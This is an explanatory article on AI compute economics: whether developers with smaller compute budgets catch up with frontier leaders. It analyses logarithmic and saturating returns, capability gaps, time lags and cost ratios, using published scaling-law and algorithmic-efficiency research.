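# Diminishing returns, capability ceilings and whether AI followers catch up with leaders

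## What does it mean for a follower in AI to catch up?

Catch-up in artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which developers with small budgets reach the performance of developers with the largest ones. The most important resource is compute, the number of computing operations used to train or run a model. A few companies have far more compute than everyone else, which usually makes their models better. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls every year, so small companies can eventually develop abilities that once required a large one. Some researchers therefore expect the rest of the field to draw level, while others expect a lasting oligopoly. The answer matters to governments because overseeing a few companies covers the most capable systems only if leads last. If leads fade, many developers will have comparable systems, including some who are careless or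 hostile.

Here, the leader is the developer with the most compute, and a follower is a developer with a fraction of it. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date.

### What a training budget buys

A model learns during training, when software runs it over a very large set of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Researchers measure the compute this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) splits that growth into two factors. Each year, chips delivered about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and companies spent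 about 3.57 times as much.

The factor of 1.4 is the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance, usually measured in operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of the chip's price, as in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, fits a slightly faster rate of about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The gain comes from more powerful chips rather than cheaper ones. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

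Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets out of each operation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, proposed measuring it by holding performance constant and tracking how much compute is needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in image recognition in 2012. They trained later designs only until they matched its performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

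Progress in language models has been faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. Their 95% interval is wide, running from around 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold progress a year. A forum post of February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists two other estimates, of about 3-fold and about 4-fold a year. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

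Effective compute measures the combined effect of spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, which multiply each other. A developer who runs the same number of operations with algorithms twice as efficient has twice the effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest experiments used 300,000 times more operations in 2018 than in 2012 and that each operation did about 25 times as much, which makes a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. With the yearly factors that Gundlach and colleagues use, 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms, a developer with a constant budget still increases its effective compute almost fourfold a year.

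### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account of how these gains affect competition. In its model, hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* operations, *b = f_h(i)*, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p = f_a(b)*. The performance that a given investment buys is therefore *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, a relation the paper calls compute investment efficiency, or compute efficiency for short. Both functions improve with time, so the same investment buys higher performance a year later.

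On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, progress moves the whole curve up and to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves shows the *access effect*, which is that a given level of performance costs less than before, so more developers can afford it. The vertical distance shows the *performance effect*, which is that a given investment yields more performance.

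Pilz and colleagues illustrate the falling cost of training with ImageNet. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 ($1,112.60 and $4.60 in the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*). This fall in the cost of the same accuracy is the access effect. The performance effect is that someone who still had $1,112.60 to spend in 2021 could buy about 240 times as much training as 93% accuracy required, and could use it to train a better classifier.

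The example somewhat overstates the speed of technical progress, because dollar costs also fall when cloud providers compete and engineers learn to use chips more fully. Hernandez and Brown point to a contest with nearly the same accuracy target in which entrants cut the cost by a factor of 184, while the number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold.

The two effects, and much of the reasoning around them, predate the work on compute. Pilz and colleagues credit *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines what would happen if AI systems learned as much from less data. Tucker and colleagues found that small firms would gain abilities they lacked, but large firms would improve as well, and an efficiency gain open to everyone does not change who ranks first. The common intuition that such a gain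 would expose data-rich incumbents to competition from data-poor firms is therefore only partly correct. Tucker and colleagues also noted that if a task has a bound on performance, the absolute difference between firms eventually shrinks.

To show how the effects play out over time, Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers with different budgets. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies or big firms that build AI into their products, invest significantly without aiming for the frontier. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. Pilz and colleagues also suppose that a useful ability, "Capability X", appears once a model passes a certain level of performance.

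At first, nobody can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, then the individual. By the time the individual does, the other two have moved on to substantially higher levels, and the large investor may have found a Capability Y that nobody else can yet reproduce.

Pilz and colleagues infer from this that, without a ceiling on performance, large compute investors keep their advantage and continue to discover new capabilities first, because the same gain that brings an old capability within a small budget also raises the best achievable performance. They also argue that smaller actors can approach the leaders where there is a ceiling. For example, a model that already reads handwritten digits correctly more than 99% of the time has little left to gain from more compute, while models that match it keep getting cheaper to train.

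The first claim is very secure as a statement about rank, because it requires only that more compute gives more performance and that everyone shares the efficiency gains. It implies much less about the size of the lead. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and assert nothing about the slopes, so a leader who "keeps an advantage" could be pulling away, holding a constant distance (as happens when performance rises with the logarithm of compute), or holding a margin that shrinks towards zero. They allow for the last case, noting that quickly diminishing returns might act much like a ceiling. Whether followers catch up therefore depends on the shape of the curve and on what one measures.

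### Gap, lag and cost ratio

There are at least three ways to state how far behind a follower is, and they can move differently.

The *gap* is the difference in performance on one date. If the leader's model answers 90% of a test correctly and the follower's 60%, the gap is 30 points. This is the natural measure for a customer choosing between two models today, but it depends on the units. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are five points. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two measures of much the same ability can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap is closing.

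The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. It matters most to anyone who must prepare for a capability before it spreads. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the interval between a leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many groups with fewer resources. During that interval, governments and the leading companies can still build defences.

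The *cost ratio for equal performance* is the factor by which the follower would have to multiply its spending to match the leader's performance on the same date. An investor deciding whether to fund a challenger would want this number. If both developers pay the same price for chips and use equally good algorithms, it equals the compute ratio. If chip prices are the same but the leader has a private algorithm that doubles its efficiency, a compute ratio of 16 means a cost ratio of 32.

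An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and that shared efficiency gains quadruple everyone's effective compute each year, close to the rate above. Suppose also that each fourfold increase in effective compute halves the share of test questions a model gets wrong.

| Year | Leader's score (%) | Follower's score (%) | Gap (points) | Lag (years) | Cost ratio |
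|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 90 | 7.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 98.75 | 95 | 3.75 | 2 | 16 |

The gap in scores falls from 30 points to under four, but only because scores can't exceed 100%. The follower stays two years behind the leader, reaching 90% in year 3 and 95% in year 4. On any of these dates, it would still have to spend 16 times as much to match the leader.

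The lag stays constant because it doesn't depend on the test. The follower reaches the leader's old level once shared gains have multiplied its effective compute by 16, which takes two years at a factor of four a year, whatever the shape of the curve. In general, the lag in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor. The lag can therefore grow even if the compute ratio stays the same. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware kept improving, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same ratio of 16 would mean a lag of more than eight years.

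### Three simplifying assumptions

Arguments about catch-up usually start from a simplified world, and three of its features do much of the work.

**Shared efficiency gains.** Every developer gets the same improvement in chips and algorithms, which multiplies its compute by a common factor and so leaves the ratio between leader and follower unchanged. Tucker and colleagues also considered gains that work like a fixed quantity of extra data for everyone, as when all firms can draw on the same outside source. Gains of that kind would narrow the ratio. In terms of compute, if a leader with 100 units and a follower with 10 each received the equivalent of 90 more, their ratio would fall from 10 to 1.9.

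In practice, leaders keep some gains to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and that companies such as Google and Amazon design their own chips. Some gains also help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the improvement since an older type of language model is only about 7.9 times at the performance level of a very small training run (10^15 FLOP), far less than estimates for large models. Fogelson and colleagues treat such scale-dependent progress as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending. They argue that followers still benefit in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether.

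Under a fixed compute ratio, the leader's and follower's budgets can grow, but only in proportion to each other. Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor's investment stays constant, then relax this assumption because the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others. They cite a training cost of at least $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues model a widening gap, in which a follower on a fixed budget faces a leader who spends 3.57 times more every year. A fixed ratio is more favorable to followers than a widening one, so an analysis should say when it departs from a fixed ratio.

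If each developer used only models it trained itself, a follower would have only the abilities that its own compute could produce. Real followers can also pay to use a leader's model over the internet, or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, as Meta's Llama 2 was from July 2023. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and some may steal the parameters. Any of these can shorten a lag without the follower adding any chips, so a short measured lag is weak evidence about what the follower's own compute can do.

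## Why does a fixed compute ratio leave a constant gap under logarithmic returns?

Returns to compute are logarithmic when multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of performance. If ten times the compute adds 5 points, a hundred times adds 10. Under this rule, a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind, however fast chips and algorithms improve.

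Under logarithmic returns, performance is *P = a + k ln(E × C)*, where *C* is the number of operations a developer uses, *E* is the efficiency that all developers share, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. The product *E × C* is effective compute. The constant *k* sets how much performance rises when effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, and *a* sets the zero of the performance scale.

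Suppose the follower has compute *C* and the leader has *R × C*. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so their performance is:

- Follower: *a + k ln E + k ln C*
- Leader: *a + k ln E + k ln C + k ln R*

Subtracting the follower's capability from the leader's leaves a gap of *k ln R*. The shared efficiency *E* cancels, so an improvement that makes every operation ten times as productive adds *k ln 10* to both developers' capabilities and leaves the gap unchanged. The size of the budgets cancels too, so a developer with $10 million leads one with $1 million by as much as a developer with $10 billion leads one with $1 billion.

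The conceptual curves of Pilz and colleagues implied only that the leader stays ahead. A logarithmic curve also determines the size of the lead, and it is the only smooth curve on which the gap depends on the compute ratio alone. At a fixed ratio, the gap closes as both developers grow if the curve flattens faster than a logarithm, and widens if it flattens more slowly, as a square root does. The constant-gap result is therefore useful only to the extent that real measures of ability follow a logarithm fairly closely.

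### How long the follower waits

As before, the lag in years is *ln R / ln g*, where *g* is the factor by which both developers' effective compute grows each year. With logarithmic returns, the two developers' capabilities rise over time along parallel straight lines. Each line rises by *k ln g* a year and the vertical gap between them is *k ln R*, so dividing the gap by the slope gives the same lag.

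With a compute ratio of 10, constant budgets and the yearly factors of Gundlach and colleagues, *g* is 3.92 and the lag is about 20 months. If both developers also triple their spending every year, *g* rises to 11.76 and the lag falls to about 11 months. The gap on any given date is still *k ln 10*, but both developers are improving faster, so the follower reaches the leader's earlier position sooner.

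A short lag can therefore mean either that the follower is close to the leader in compute or that the whole field is moving quickly. The lag also grows slowly with the compute ratio, because it depends on *ln R*. At the slower pace, a hundredfold disadvantage in compute means a lag of 40 months, only twice the lag from a tenfold disadvantage.

### One index from many benchmarks

Testing whether performance is linear in the logarithm of compute requires a scale that, unlike a percentage score, has no minimum or maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a longer scale by joining many tests together.

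Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. If two students took different exams, one can still compare them when enough other students took both. The model assigns each AI system one number for ability, *A*, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, *D*. It then assumes that

*score = σ(s × (A − D))*

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope *s* reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a system one unit above scores 73%, and one three units above scores 95%.

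A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, here 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the scale would leave the fit equally good, so the researchers fixed it by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI applies the same method, with the numbers rescaled, to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

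The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so it does not assume that ability follows a trend in either. Frontier ability rose nearly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ability also appeared to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Ho and colleagues measured the slope, *k*, by comparing models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, so that the better algorithms in newer, larger models would not inflate the estimate. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is the constant gap that the formula predicts for a compute ratio of 10. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, the follower lags by about eight months.

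The index also correlates closely with the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. On the fitted relation, a difference of 0.39 units corresponds to tasks about four times as long. A constant gap on the index therefore means a constant ratio between two models' time horizons, so the difference in hours grows as both models improve.

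This evidence for a straight line is suggestive but thin. Each Llama family has four models, too few to reveal a gentle bend, and the three slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. Ability also has no natural unit. The S-shaped function is a choice, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores equally well. Another choice could stretch one end of the scale and bend the straight line slightly. Fogelson and colleagues do give some reason to expect a logarithm. They argue that a model's error rate falls by about the same proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Ability measured as the number of tenfold reductions in error would then rise in equal steps.

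### Newer estimates of efficiency

The same index gives a new estimate of algorithmic progress. Once *k* is known, any ability a model has beyond what its compute predicts must come from better algorithms or data. Among frontier models, this surplus grew by about 0.3 units a year. Dividing by *k* and undoing the logarithm gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, about twice the rate in the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The yearly fall was ninefold for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size.

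*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by contrast, adds up the gains from individual innovations between 2012 and 2023 and accounts for only 2.1-fold progress a year. The table shows how these estimates change the lag for a compute ratio of 10, assuming 1.4-fold hardware progress throughout.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Source | Lag with constant budgets (months) | Lag if both triple spending yearly (months) |
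|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 26 | 13 |
| 2.8-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 20 | 11 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 13 | 9 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 11 | 8 |

The disagreement about algorithms matters less than one might expect, especially when spending is also growing quickly. But the newer estimate is much more uncertain than the table suggests. For frontier models, it ranges from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year, which would put the lag with constant budgets between almost seven years and about six months. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about *k*. The Llama 3.1 models gained least from extra compute, so using their slope attributes much more of the field's progress to algorithms, about twentyfold a year. The researchers could not explain the low value and trust it less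 than the others.

None of these figures affects the gap. If *k* and *R* are the same, a follower that waits 26 months has the same capability gap on any given date as one that waits 11.

### How much is compute and how much is private technique?

So far, *E* has been the same for every developer. If developers have private techniques, each has its own efficiency, and the gap becomes *k ln R* plus *k ln(E_leader / E_follower)*. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader if it were ten times as efficient.

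Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two terms. They collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025, and used results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test across academic subjects. They converted each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. They then fitted a regression that split the log-odds into the effects of the logarithm of compute, the release period and the developer, plus a remainder for each model.

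A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A developer with ten times the compute of its rival would therefore score about 69% when the rival scores 50%, and about 90% when the rival scores 80%. The gap is 0.79 in log-odds in both cases, although it shrinks from about 19 percentage points to about 10.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. From Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared algorithmic progress 0.7 and developer technique 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient relative to OpenAI's other models.

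Developers' private techniques mattered more below the top models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and the developer's identity about 14%. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers, though DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Shared progress amounted to a 7.5-fold gain over the whole period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

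Some of this "secret sauce" may be uncounted compute. The paper counts distillation from teacher models among developers' techniques, but its compute figures cover only the training of the model itself. A small model that learned from a large one will look very efficient because its figure excludes the compute used to train the large one.

Among the 122 models from major developers, the regression slope was 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. If that drop is real, returns on this benchmark are flattening even in log-odds, and the gap from a fixed compute ratio should be shrinking. The 5,000-fold growth in compute would then explain about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise between the two frontier models. However, errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and those errors are probably worst for the largest models.

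The leading companies do not publish the numbers. For large closed models, the only source Mertens and colleagues knew of was a set of estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call subject to substantial uncertainty. Their main results hold without the 16 models that depend on those estimates, but those are the models of most interest. The estimated advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic are equivalent to using compute roughly nine or ten times as efficiently as small developers, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

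The evidence on closed models of 2026 is weaker still. The sample of Mertens and colleagues ends in March 2025. It leaves out reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, because nobody outside the companies had good data on that compute. Yet every model that advanced the frontier on the Rosetta Stone index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues add that companies often do not disclose whether a model was distilled from another, and that OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

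The compute ratio between two closed models of 2026 is a rough guess. If the guess is 10 and the true ratio is 30, the predicted capability gap is about a third too small. If compute grows 3.92-fold a year, the lag is almost ten months longer than predicted.

### What makes the gap grow

The derivation holds *R* fixed. If the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's, the gap grows in proportion to time. In the scenario of Gundlach and colleagues, where only the leader's spending grows (3.57-fold a year), the gap widens each year by *k ln 3.57*, or about 0.21 units on the index of Ho and colleagues. After five years, two developers who started level would be as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The time lag also grows. The follower would not reach the leader's year-5 level until late in the tenth year.

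When both developers' effective compute grows exponentially but the leader's grows faster, the performance gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than *ln ln C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues proved this for measures that have no upper limit and grow smoothly enough. The logarithm of effective compute rises in a straight line for each developer, with a steeper slope for the leader. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of the two slopes into a fixed difference, so *ln ln C* gives a constant gap here, just as *ln C* does when the compute ratio is fixed.

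The leader's spending can't outgrow the follower's forever, because revenue eventually has to justify it. If the two budgets then grew at the same rate, the gap would stay the same size.

A gap can also widen if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. The main evidence comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the network it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a strict target for prediction error, compared with the 7.9 times already mentioned for a looser target. Extrapolating this trend, the paper estimates that switching to the Transformer was worth a factor of 352 in compute at 2023 levels.

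Better rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data also helped mainly at scale, with a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms. Most other refinements gave about the same benefit at every scale tested. The total gain since 2012 was about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels and perhaps 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP. The 20-fold gain is smaller than the gain from hardware over a decade.

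*E* no longer cancels in the formula if it differs between leader and follower. Suppose a leader uses ten times as many operations as a follower, and a new design multiplies the follower's effective compute by 20 and the leader's by 40. The ratio of their effective compute rises from 10 to 20, and the gap grows by *k ln 2*. The follower still gains from the design but ends up further behind.

There is fairly good evidence that the gap widened this way once, although it rests on extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and researchers have spent far less effort on finding the best way to scale an LSTM than a Transformer. That episode is a weaker guide to the future, because once every developer uses Transformers, their steeper returns are already part of *k*, and the gap widens again only if another innovation steepens the curve. Mertens and colleagues tested for steepening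 by letting the slope on compute differ between their three periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Efficiency also improved below the frontier. In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Even the one of those models trained with the least compute used more than 10^21 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much as the run with an estimated 20-fold gain, so the two findings do not conflict. A company that trains at a tenth or a hundredth of the leader's scale has probably received most of the gains, but an individual with a few chips may not have. Whether followers have gained faster than leaders has to be judged from the measured lags.

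### Poor returns and durable leads

Under logarithmic returns, each equal step in performance takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the last, such as ten times as much. Such returns may seem too poor to support a lasting lead. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for linear gains is usually a sign of a brute-force method, like trying every combination of a lock. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard estimate of how error falls with compute, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step, but each step usually still takes many times more than the last.

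The objection is right that capability gains are expensive, but they are expensive for the follower too. To close the gap, the follower has to multiply its compute by *R*, however low the returns are. Low returns mean a small *k*, so the leader gets a small lead for its money, but they do not make that lead temporary.

Diminishing returns do make the gap cheaper to close than to extend. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion and the follower $100 million, with equal efficiency. The follower can catch up by spending another $900 million, while the leader would have to spend another $9 billion to double its lead. The lead lasts only while the follower cannot raise the $900 million, or while the leader responds by increasing its own budget in proportion. The constant gap therefore depends on budgets as much as on technology. Whether the leader keeps spending depends on what customers or governments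 will pay for the extra performance, which may be worth far more than its size on an index suggests.

Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that diminishing returns are best understood as a rising burden of time, power and hardware, which developers can sustain only if chips, algorithms and systems keep improving. If those improvements slowed for everyone, progress would become harder for the leader and the follower by the same factor. The capability gap between them would stay the same, but the follower's lag in time would grow.

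## Why does the gap close when returns saturate?

Returns to compute saturate when each doubling of compute adds less performance than the one before, because performance is nearing a limit. An efficiency gain that both the leader and the follower share then improves the follower's performance more, so the gap shrinks. The best-studied example is a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text.

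A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 nats. No model can bring the loss to zero, because writers are partly unpredictable. After "a cup of", for example, either "tea" or "coffee" could reasonably come next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this floor with the loss of the best possible predictor, which more parameters or data cannot lower.

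### A gap that shrinks by a fifth each year

The standard scaling law for loss is

*L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)*

where *C* is effective compute and *L₀* is the irreducible loss. The remaining term is the reducible loss, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it falls. Gundlach and colleagues use *L₀* = 1.7, *A* = 1070 and *α* = 0.155. With these values, a training run of 10^20 operations leaves a reducible loss of 0.85 nats, and a run of 10^21 leaves 0.59. Every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of whatever reducible loss remains.

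Suppose the follower has effective compute *C* and the leader has *R × C*. The irreducible loss cancels, and the gap is

*A × C^(−α) × (1 − R^(−α))*

For a compute ratio of 10, the bracket equals 0.30, so the gap is always 30% of the follower's reducible loss and shrinks along with it. If shared progress multiplies *C* by *g* each year, it multiplies the gap by *g^(−α)*. With *g* = 3.92, the growth in effective compute on a constant budget, this factor is 0.81, so the gap falls by about 19% a year and halves every 3.3 years.

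The gap closes because the follower gains more from the same improvement. If a new algorithm makes everyone's operations ten times as productive, the follower goes from 10^20 to 10^21 effective operations and cuts its loss by 0.26 nats, while the leader goes from 10^21 to 10^22 and cuts its loss by only 0.18. On a logarithmic curve, both would gain the same amount. The follower is still about 20 months behind, as it would be on any curve, but 20 months of progress eventually makes very little difference to the loss.

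### How certain is the exponent?

The value 0.155 comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. The study's formula has one term that falls as a power of model size, with exponent 0.339, and another that falls as a power of the amount of training text, with exponent 0.285. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that the two terms combine into a single power of compute if the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training text. The combined exponent is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, which is 0.155.

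Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind the fit from the original plots and found the reported confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. With the corrected constants, Pearce and Song get an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82 nats, against 1.69 in the original. The general result has held up better than the original numbers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original study's model sizes could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15%, and that the choice barely affected the estimates.

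A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues gives a much smaller exponent of 0.057. Pearce and Song trace the difference to small models, a narrower way of counting parameters, and a formula with no irreducible term, or floor. Leaving out the floor has a large effect. In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% but the total loss by only 10%, from 2.55 to 2.29. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports the same problem in six models from the Pythia family, where ignoring the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

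The results in the table depend heavily on the exponent. The last two columns assume that the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year while the follower's stays constant.

| Exponent | Basis | Yearly fall in the gap at a fixed ratio | Time for that gap to halve (years) | Peak of the gap if only the leader's spending grows (years) | Compute ratio at that peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | Corrected Chinchilla constants | 22% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 40 |
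| 0.155 | Original Chinchilla constants | 19% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 70 |
| 0.057 | Kaplan's fit without a floor | 7% | 8.9 | 9.1 | about 100,000 |

The two Chinchilla exponents lead to similar forecasts. The smallest exponent is the least credible because it was fitted to total loss, but the formula for the gap applies it to reducible loss.

### When only the leader's spending grows

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether the gap closes even if the leader's compute keeps growing faster. In their scenario, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations, and only the leader increases its spending. The follower's effective compute then grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

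The gap after *t* years is

*A × C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))*

where *C₀* is the compute both started with. The gap is zero at first, because the developers start level, and then widens as the leader pulls ahead. Later, the leader has removed nearly all its reducible loss and has little left to gain. The gap then consists almost entirely of the follower's own reducible loss, which keeps falling by 19% a year.

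It peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. The follower's reducible loss falls at a rate of *α ln 3.92* times its current size, and the leader's at *α ln 14* times its own. These speeds match when the leader's reducible loss is *ln 3.92 / ln 14*, or 52%, of the follower's. Since the leader's share is also *3.57^(−αt)*, the peak comes at

*t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α ln 3.57)*

which is about 3.3 years for an exponent of 0.155. With the older exponent of 0.057, the formula gives about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten).

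| Years | Compute ratio | Follower's reducible loss (nats) | Leader's reducible loss (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 8 | 26,000 | 0.156 | 0.032 | 0.124 |
| 12 | 4.3 million | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

By year 12, the leader spends $4.3 billion for every $1,000 the follower spends, yet its model predicts text only slightly better. The follower's lag in time keeps growing, as it would on a logarithmic curve, by about 11 months every year. The two models' losses can therefore converge without the follower catching up along the curve.

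The leader's spending has less effect on the gap than one might expect. If it stopped growing after year 5, the gap in year 12 would be 0.042 nats instead of 0.061. Starting positions matter even less in the long run. If the leader started with 70 times the follower's compute, the gap would be largest on the first day and shrink from then on.

Gundlach and colleagues date the start of the race to 2017, when they estimate that a state-of-the-art training budget was $1,000. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and under the formula, the leader's advantage over a developer with that budget is largest in the early to mid-2020s. If loss is the right measure, that advantage is now shrinking.

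The formula with a single power of compute also assumes that developers can keep adding text as they enlarge their models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a bound in which only the scarcer resource, compute or text, limits progress. Under this bound, a leader that ran out of new text would gain little from more chips, and its followers would narrow the gap sooner.

### From loss to things people care about

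Few users care how well a model predicts text for its own sake, so Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons to think that convergence in loss carries over to useful abilities.

They first linked loss to scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Because companies seldom publish losses, they inferred each model's loss from its size and training data using the Chinchilla law. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores. On this curve, the gap between the leader and a developer with a constant budget starts small, grows, and then closes as both approach the top. The fitted curve levels off at about 80%, below the test's maximum of 100%, because no model in their data scored higher.

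They also considered jobs in which a model must get several steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, a job of *p* steps succeeds with probability *q^p*. Longer jobs prolong the leader's advantage. If the leader gets each step right 98% of the time and the follower 95%, the gap is three points on a single step but 13 points on a job with five steps (90% against 77%). In their model, longer jobs also had a smaller peak gap, but this is because success on a single step was capped at 80%, which limits success on five steps to 33%. With a higher ceiling, the peak would shrink much less.

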